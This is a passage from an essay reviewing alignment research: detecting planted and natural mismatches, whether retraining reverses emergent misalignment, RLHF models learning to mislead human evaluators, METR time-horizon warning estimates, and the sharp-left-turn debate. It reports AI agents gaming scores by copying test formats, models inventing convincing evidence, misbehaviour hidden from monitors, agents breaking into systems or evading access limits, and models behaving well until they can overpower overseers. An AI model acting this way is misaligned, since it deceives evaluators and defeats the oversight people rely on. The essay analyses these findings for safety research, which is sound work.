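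### Do natural mismatches leave the same traces?

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, argued for looking inside AI systems. Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan that would find a wide range of problems in a model, including deception, and he cited the hidden-objective game as practical experience. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei expected reliable scans within five to ten years and worried that very powerful AI would arrive first. Researchers had found over 30 million features in one of Anthropic's medium-sized models, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

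Planted behaviours may make this goal look closer than it is. Researchers usually add them at the end of training, with data about little else, and this can leave traces. The AuditBench investigator discovered that one model favoured Anthropic because the model, when made to write users' messages, invented users who said they worked there. The model was probably reproducing its training data. A mismatch that developed gradually from billions of ordinary documents would be unlikely to leave such a clear trace.

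*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily the quirk can be found. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often across methods. Four tools for examining the models' internals still gave very different results depending on the method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into an ordinary stage of training, and usually much harder when one model had learned them from another's answers. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the effect could be larger or smaller in bigger models.

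*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary models without planting anything in them. Its system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma model answered that a line of code would pick a random number between 2 and 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The code had misleading labels, "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with those labels and in one of 30 when CHIVE changed them to "a" and "b".

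The researchers then asked another AI to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. This AI read the conversation, and in some tests it could also use one of three tools for examining the model's activity. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but none improved the AI's predictions here.

Karvonen and colleagues' suggested explanation is that a planted secret often shows up as a concept that is out of place, such as a hidden word that appears nowhere in the conversation, while the cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt already. The tools' reports included both the misleading feature and the mistake but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. The researchers checked one tool's reports on edits that did change the behaviour, and only 0.6% of those reports included the causal link.

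This is the most direct evidence against assuming that success on planted mismatches will carry over to natural ones, but it isn't conclusive. The tools could only read the model's activity, not alter it. CHIVE also selects behaviours whose causes it can find by editing the prompt, so tools might be more useful where no such edit exists. Natural mismatches may be easier to find in one respect, because nobody has trained Gemma to hide its confusion about "max" and "min".

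Planted behaviours are simple as well as recent. Sheshadri and colleagues can describe each behaviour they planted in a sentence, so an investigator can guess it and a judge can check the guess. If an AI's concept of "harm" differed from ours in hundreds of small, unrelated ways, an investigator could find several and still know little about the rest.

### Testing a concept from the outside

CHIVE's edits are a useful test that needs no access to the network's internals, and a full investigation costs about $1–2. Another test that works without this access compares a model's description of a concept with its use of the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. People who can explain a concept can usually recognise ordinary examples of it, so examiners often treat a good definition as a sign of understanding.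 But a language model's definition may show only that the model has learned how people describe the concept.

Developers could also ask a model why it did something. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models got much better at it. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that the models had special knowledge of themselves. This is discouraging for Harms's hope that an AI could search its own mind for signs of scheming. Researchers have also reported that the written reasoning of frontier models is becoming harder to monitor.

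The two outside tests suit different concepts. Checking whether a model misapplies a definition requires cases with a known right answer, which are easy to find for rhyme but hard to find for consent. Editing a prompt requires only a change that shouldn't affect the answer. If a model's answer about whether a patient consented changes when only the patient's name is changed, something is wrong, even if people disagree about the case. But a model that always counts silence as consent would still pass this test, because changing the name wouldn't change its answer.

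## Does further training remove a mismatch or only its visible signs?

A developer who finds a mismatch will usually try to train it away, then run the same test again. A better result may mean that the model's concept or goal has changed, or only that the model now does well on that test. KataGo's first repair looked complete until the attacker was trained further, but other repairs have held up better.

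### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still played well, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

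The reward was correct, but going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so training didn't distinguish between them. The researchers then trained a series of agents, moving the coin in a different share of the training levels for each. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often reduced the problem further.

The wrong goal can't have reduced those agents' reward by much. In *CoinRun* (2023), which trained the same kind of agent, a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random got the coin in 55.5% of levels. At that rate, an agent that ignores the coin would miss it in about 45% of the altered levels, which is fewer than one training level in 100. So a small difference in reward can be enough to change a goal, if training includes some cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different results.

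Success rates in such tests can also be misleading without a baseline. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but this was less than four percentage points better than the baseline. Even that difference could be because the agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, not because it had partly learned to pursue the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained each agent from scratch, so their experiment shows how to prevent a wrong goal, not how to repair an existing one. The amount of variety needed in training also differs between games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents still headed for the corner unless the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area during training.

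A single agent can also have more than one wrong goal. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how good each position was. The critic gave high values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions its critic rated highest. Correcting the critic might therefore not have corrected the actor.

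### Reversing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, at first seemed very easy to undo. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

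*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes a broader test that combined 12 sources of misalignment with 12 kinds of corrective data in three smaller open models. Misalignment was low after most kinds of correction, whatever its source.

The copy of GPT-4o retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that data from a different subject may mainly suppress the wider misbehaviour, while data from the same subject does more to reverse the original training. On a broader set of questions, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

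Fast repairs can also depend on incidental features of the data, such as answer length. *An Emergent Mirage* reports experiments in which researchers trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the repair seemed to last even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make a repaired model misaligned again. They used only one model and mostly one dataset, so other repairs may not have this weakness.

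Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for misalignment that such repairs leave behind. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful answers, after which it did well on the usual test questions. When they asked the same questions but told the model to write its answers as Python strings, which made the prompts more like the insecure code data, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times as high. It was still only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400, but GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers. The repair therefore removed most, but not all, of the problem even on these prompts.

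Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid much more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, the model almost never misbehaved on the usual questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt looked like code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

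One repair made the hidden problem worse. Researchers had trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction to the training examples, telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The instruction was meant to explain the strange answers, so that the model wouldn't give them without it. This mostly worked, but when the instruction was present, the model said it was Hitler close to 100% of the time. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

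Developers can sometimes avoid a repair by stopping training earlier. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on medical data, early stopping would have prevented untruthfulness from spreading to other subjects in 67% of cases.

Developers can also constrain a model's internal activity during training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty on internal features linked to misalignment. It worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training. When the researchers replaced the penalised layer's activity with that of the original model, the misbehaviour stopped. This suggests the cause still passed through that layer in a form the penalty didn't cover. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a better result from removing the relevant directions completely instead of penalising them, and the improvement held through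 a second pass. In general, training a model against a monitor can make misbehaviour harder to see, because avoiding detection earns the same reward as behaving well.

### Ten failures with public tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to repair ten failures that researchers could already measure, including deception, hallucination and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small open model, trying each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sharing their results.

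Each failure had three to five tests for the agents to improve on. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The researchers then combined the test results using a geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the nth root. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would average 40%, but its geometric mean would be zero. This stopped the agents from getting a high overall score by doing well on one test and neglecting the others. The researchers also disqualified methods that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

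To check whether the repairs worked beyond these tests, the researchers hid one test for each failure from the agents. The agents' leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The selected methods also did better in almost every comparison in automated conversational audits, and their gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked on just one test, the result didn't generalise, so a developer who repairs a model against a single test may improve little besides its score on that test.

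Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts by trying to improve the score without improving the method. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in ten it built training data that copied a test's format. None of these attempts became a method that the researchers reported.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and raised that version's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is harder to interpret because Sonnet was trying to improve the audit score itself. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, which rules out one way of gaming the audit but not others.

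Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that have public tests, and they give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a problem too hard to supervise this way. They didn't test whether the repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### When human approval is the target

In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. Wentworth argued that this training favours mistakes people overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

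In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct decisions, and neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

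The researchers trained one version of the reading model with general ratings of chatbot answers and another with ratings collected for this task. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in a standard set. These tests stood in for human judgement because the students judged programs mostly by a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
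|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of such training, gives the change in correctness as −1.8 points for the first row. In the second row, the evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF than they would have by guessing at random.

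The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the programs after RLHF, spending longer on them and writing more tests. Before RLHF, an incorrect program typically failed the evaluator's first test. Afterwards, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, and they were harder to read. The reading model had invented evidence even before RLHF, but its inventions became more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

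Wen and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less. The reading model's arguments were often unconvincing because its training did not reward good explanations. This comparison is the best evidence that the choice of reward caused the problem, since the tasks and the type of training were otherwise the same.

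Looking inside the models didn't help either. One type of probe detects flawed programs almost perfectly when they come from a model with a planted backdoor, but it did little better than chance on the programs written after RLHF. This agrees with the later finding that tools that work on planted mismatches may fail on natural ones.

The models in these experiments had only about seven billion parameters, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better. But *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar effect. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, an increase of 48%. On questions about products for sale, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements, and used more empty rhetoric and vague wording.

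The errors aren't always subtle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering. When a user claimed to be God, the model treated the claim as profound. The user may have been a poor judge of that answer, but anyone else reading it could see the problem.

### Where the right answer comes from

Across most of these results, further training tended to repair the mismatch when it used an answer that didn't depend on the evaluator's impression, such as where the coin was or whether code was secure. Training aimed at the evaluator's impression tended to improve that impression instead.

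However, further training can leave a mismatch in place even when the right answers are available. The rules of Go determine who won, but repairs to KataGo still failed against new attackers. The position of the cheese was just as certain, yet agents kept heading for the corner. After Dubiński and colleagues used good answers to repair GPT-4o, some misalignment remained on prompts that looked like code. In each case, training probably included too few situations in which the faulty concept or goal led to a different result from the correct one.

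The programming experiment doesn't fit neatly either. Whether a program passes two tests is objective, but many wrong programs pass both, so a weak test can mislead people just as a hurried evaluator can.

The work on ten failures may be an exception in the other direction. AI judges graded some of the tests, so the training partly targeted their impressions, yet the repairs still carried over to hidden tests and audits. Using several different tests may have made any one judge's mistakes less useful to exploit. But AI models also carried out the audits, so a mistake AI judges share could have survived all of these checks.

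Repairing a mismatch therefore requires reliable answers in cases where the right and wrong concepts give different results. For coins, developers can create as many of these cases as they like by moving the coins around. For a concept like consent, they have to find the cases, and they have no rule book or measuring instrument for determining whether a confused patient really agreed to an operation.

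For some concepts, a model only has to match people's judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), for example, concerns vision models and human judgements of which things are similar. If the aim is for a model to rate the same pictures as similar as people do, people's judgements are the right target, and agreement with them can't conceal an error about some further fact.

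Consent is different because people can be wrong about it by their own standards. Someone who reads a tidy summary of a conversation may think the patient agreed, then change their mind after reading the whole transcript. A model trained on people's first judgments would learn to write tidy summaries whether or not the patient agreed.

Careful judgement can sometimes serve as the independent answer. The correct answers in the reading task also came from people, but from groups of three to five who had no time limit and hadn't read the model's arguments. Developers could do the same for consent by having a panel study each case before the model offers an opinion. They could then train on the panel's answers and check whether quick approval still matches them. This would be slow and expensive, so it could cover only a small share of cases, but the CoinRun result suggests that may be enough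 if the right cases are included.

Panel members may also disagree with one another. If three out of five think the patient consented, training on the majority's answer would teach the model the majority's concept of consent, and a later test would count the minority's view as a mistake.

Careful people can also share a blind spot, as even the most thorough observers of the SmartVault would. Training a model on the panel's answers would then teach it to copy the blind spot.

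## Would there be enough time between the first sign and serious harm?

Repairing a mismatch carefully takes time, and developers keep building more capable systems in the meantime. The time between the first sign and serious harm therefore has to be long enough to notice the mismatch, repair it, and check that the repair worked.

### Counting the doublings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. If horizons grow exponentially, then

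warning time = log₂(H₂ ÷ H₁) × T

H₁ is the horizon at which developers could first see the mismatch, H₂ is the horizon at which it could do serious harm, and T is how long horizons take to double. The logarithm gives the number of doublings between H₁ and H₂.

Suppose an AI is wrong about what counts as "permission", and the mistake first shows on tasks that take a person 8 hours. Suppose also that the mistake becomes dangerous once the AI can complete a month-long project, which is about 167 hours of work. The length of the tasks the AI can complete would have to double 4.4 times between those two points.

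The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR (2026) fitted 196 days to its whole series since 2019, 131 days to models since 2023 and 89 days to models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives about four months for the trend before METR's November update. For the update itself, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives 3.6 months. The table shows the warning time in months if harm begins at 167 hours:

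| Mismatch first visible at | Doublings left | T = 196 days | T = 4 months | T = 3.6 months | T = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.4 | 28 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 84 hours | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The middle row is closest to the present. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If serious harm became possible once models could finish month-long projects, developers who first noticed a mismatch now would have about seven months to correct it.

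Correcting a mismatch would require noticing it, diagnosing it, repairing it and testing the result. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its model had entered the Medicare portal. METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks. It was about something else, but it gives some idea of how long a serious outside inquiry takes. METR also needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. With 54 days for noticing, 11 weeks for diagnosis and two weeks for retesting, the process would take 145 days, not counting the repair. That is longer than the time horizon takes to double at any of the recent rates.

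Some problems could be found and fixed much faster. A monitor flagged OpenAI's offline agent after 15 minutes, and the AI agents that Chen and colleagues used found promising repairs within 48 hours. If retesting took two weeks, detection, repair and retesting could together take under three weeks. KataGo has taken far longer. About 17 months after the repairs began, a retrained attacker could still win most of its games against it.

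The estimates of the doubling time differ by a factor of about two, while these repair times differ by a factor of more than 20. A developer trying to judge whether there is enough time would probably learn more from studying repair times than from a better estimate of the doubling time.

### What task length leaves out

Task length is only a stand-in for capability, and METR can't measure long tasks well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks METR used until this autumn. In the example, 3.4 of the 4.4 doublings are above 16 hours. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

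The November update added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence from public models. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Some errors in the horizons don't affect this calculation, because it uses the ratio of two horizons. If both are too long by the same factor, the number of doublings stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler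 couldn't test for this bias.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many models from 2023 and 2024 had time horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range, so doubling times fitted to those years may overstate how fast progress will be on longer tasks.

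In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a broader objection using the companies' own data. On real research work, AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant gap would cancel out like any other fixed error. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and slower growth means more warning.

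The gap could also give developers more time if a mismatch shows up on tidy test tasks but can do harm only in messy real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so developers would have about 18 extra months at the latest rate. However, agents broke into real systems in the summer of 2026, when their reliability on ordinary research work was this poor, so some kinds of harm don't require long real-world projects.

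A model could also become dangerous before its horizon reaches the length of a dangerous task. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. A model with an 8-hour horizon would then complete about one month-long task in 22. If developers ran thousands of copies, some could succeed at a dangerous project before the horizon began the 4.4 doublings from 8 hours to a month. METR's data suggest that success is less random than this. Among tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always completed roughly a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies wouldn't help with tasks the model always fails, but one copy would already be enough for any dangerous task it always completes.

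An AI also needs less than a month to do a person's month of work. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a 167-hour month of work would take about 33 hours, so a developer who hadn't noticed the mismatch earlier would have only a day and a half to notice the harmful project.

### The sharp left turn

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays about the same. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI described a way this assumption could fail, which he called the "sharp left turn".

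Soares expects that some AI system will eventually generalise far beyond its training, because ways of thinking that solve one hard problem also help with others. It could then master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology quite quickly. He doesn't expect its good behaviour to generalise as far. Failed predictions give an AI a reason to correct a false belief, but nothing in the world similarly corrects a goal that differs from what its builders wanted. The training that made the AI behave well on familiar tasks would therefore stop keeping its behaviour good just as it became dangerous.

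His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and so produced apes that liked food and sex. When humans became able to reason abstractly, they could have made having descendants their goal. Instead, they kept pursuing those pleasures and invented contraception, which let them have sex without having children.

If Soares is right, several doublings might happen within one training run, and a developer who expected 16 months of warning might get a few weeks. Earlier repairs might also stop working, so even a developer who had used the time well could have to start over.

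Later that year, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind divided the argument into three claims: that capabilities generalise to many domains, that alignment methods which used to work then fail, and that people can't intervene to correct this. They treated a sudden jump as optional. People might miss the change because it happens too fast, or they might notice it but not find a solution in time. The second failure could happen even with smooth progress, for example if a repair takes five months and capabilities double in under four.

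Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. Evolution acts on the genome, which specifies how a brain learns but contains almost nothing of what a person knows. Most of what people learned was lost when they died, until language and culture let them pass more of it on. Knowledge then accumulated, and human abilities rose quickly. AI training doesn't have this large, untapped source of progress. Gradient descent directly changes the network that does the thinking, and developers can already reuse what one model has learned when they train the next.

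Pope's explanation makes the analogy much weaker, but it doesn't rule out fast progress. He said this could still happen if AI systems contributed to AI research or deliberately looked for training data that would make them more capable. In a 2025 review of the debate, Steven Byrnes defended a version of Soares's concern that doesn't depend on evolution. He worries about an AI that keeps learning by itself, coming up with ideas, keeping the ones that work and building on them. This could take it well beyond anything its developers had trained it to handle safely.

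### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, suggests that AI contributions to AI research are already speeding up AI progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI and was confident that it didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

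The acceleration may have other explanations. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He also thinks Anthropic's public record partly reflects a company catching up with its competitors. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

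Even if METR is right, a rate of 1.9 is an acceleration and not yet a sharp left turn. Applied to time horizons, it would cut 16 months of warning to a little over eight. The larger danger is that progress keeps accelerating as each generation of models speeds up work on the next. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, 4.4 doublings would take about 13 months instead of 16. If each took half as long as the one before, those 4.4 doublings would take under seven months, and an unlimited number would fit into 7.2 months. No real process could keep that up, but if doublings were getting shorter, a recent doubling time could greatly overstate how much warning was left.

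Google DeepMind's continuity assumption allows for this, since it measures progress against research effort and not the calendar.

The public may also see a mismatch later than the developer does. METR found that Anthropic's staff were relying on unreleased models, one of which had finished training in July. By November, that model had been complete for at least three months, roughly one doubling time at the fastest rate METR has fitted. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Anyone who watches only public models could lose one doubling time of warning without realising it.

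### Can developers study the change in advance?

In December 2022 Paul Christiano discussed this question with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour was pessimistic partly because he expected what he called phase shifts, such as an AI starting to represent its knowledge or values in a qualitatively different way. He thought these changes would come too late for anyone to study them properly, and would break the tools built for looking inside earlier systems.

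Christiano asked why such a change would happen only once, and why it would happen close to a catastrophe. He thought networks were constantly finding new ways to represent information. If that's true, researchers have plenty of examples to study now. Anyone worried that a model will learn to hide a concept from a probe can train a model against the probe and check whether it does.

He also thought researchers could test most plausible approaches to alignment on systems that aren't yet dangerous. For example, if a method requires people to understand a model's internals, they can check whether they understand those of today's models. He was almost certain that researchers could study reward hacking (getting a high score by illegitimate means) in the laboratory before it became catastrophic. He thought there was a better than 50% chance that they could do the same for models that behave well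 only to pursue their own aims later, assuming that the problem arises at all.

Alfour replied with a story about two AI systems, one that plans and one that helps people check the plans. The checker is reliable for plans that cover one day. Then the planner learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, which the checker approves. Christiano accepted that this could happen but thought the story left out the step that mattered, which was how the planner acquired the new ability. He argued that both systems could be parts of the same network and learn from the same data, so whatever improved one might well improve the other.

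This is a good reply to the claim that checking must fall behind, but it doesn't show that checking will keep up. METR's November update gives some reason for doubt. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI has improved quickly at coding and maths because computers can check the answers, which is much harder to do for evaluations. If this difference continues, AI could speed up development of the next model without doing much to speed up the search for its mistakes.

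Christiano conceded that an AI that can keep notes, even with just pencil and paper, can think in ways its network can't alone. He also agreed that such a system could, in principle, deliberately disempower everyone without any representation of that fact in its network. A probe trained on the network's activity would then be unable to detect it.

He also worried that training might work only up to human level. If human ratings teach a model not to try anything a person would catch, the failure will appear only once the model can outwit people. Researchers can imitate this by giving a model an artificially weak overseer, such as a small program, and watching what the model does once it can disable the overseer. But a language model has read so much human writing that it may still behave as if a person were watching. The experiment could then look reassuring even if the model would behave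 differently once it could outwit real people.

### How much delay does a warning buy?

Developers can also gain time by slowing down. Christiano guessed that if the risk looked significant but fairly subtle, concern about it would delay development by three to six months. In his median scenario where things go badly, he expected a delay of one to two years. He thought institutional and political obstacles would make a longer delay hard to sustain.

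A delay of three to six months would matter a great deal if the mismatch became visible one doubling before it was dangerous. At the latest doubling rate, it would extend the warning from less than four months to seven to ten, enough for the 145 days of noticing, diagnosis and retesting, plus a couple of months of repair. It would add proportionally much less to a 16-month warning.

Christiano expected the evidence to persuade companies if it included both realistic tests in which an AI takeover had some chance of success and small experiments in which a model behaved well until it could overpower its overseer. Alfour expected people to dismiss laboratory results because the product already on sale seemed safe. He also thought an AI in the real world wouldn't attempt anything until it was likely to succeed, so there might be no failed attempt to learn from.

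In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after being warned by their agents' break-ins to other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to release. According to *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

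If horizons double every 3.6 months, two weeks is about an eighth of the doubling time, enough for them to grow by 9%. These first pauses were therefore much shorter than the delay Christiano expected even for a subtle risk, and they covered only part of the companies' work. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

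OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. It also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The pause had no fixed end date, so it was much closer to the kind of delay Christiano had in mind, although it involved only one company.

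Mother Jones reports that Anthropic plans to give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. That might help outsiders notice problems sooner, but the access depends on company policy, and Anthropic has already shown that it will withhold evidence it considers commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for all the leading developers to slow down voluntarily. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In November, thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* still described collective action to limit the pace as a possibility.

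Christiano has become much more worried since his discussion with Alfour. He is now on OpenAI's board, and Mother Jones quotes him, speaking for himself, as saying there is a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. He has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mother Jones describes this timeline as an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. But if he is right, a delay of one or two years would have to begin almost immediately to help.

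The events of 2026 show that developers will stop some profitable work when they see a serious problem. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 is especially encouraging because it came before any customer had used the model. But that model had visibly misbehaved in tests, and the summer's pauses followed break-ins that the companies had to explain to the affected organisations.

The first evidence against a human simulator might be a probe whose results conflicted with its answers on a few hundred questions, since a human simulator wouldn't break into anything. The probe might be wrong, and the developer would have to decide whether to halt training because of it while competitors continued. Christiano meant his guess of three to six months for roughly this kind of evidence, and none of the 2026 pauses tested that guess.
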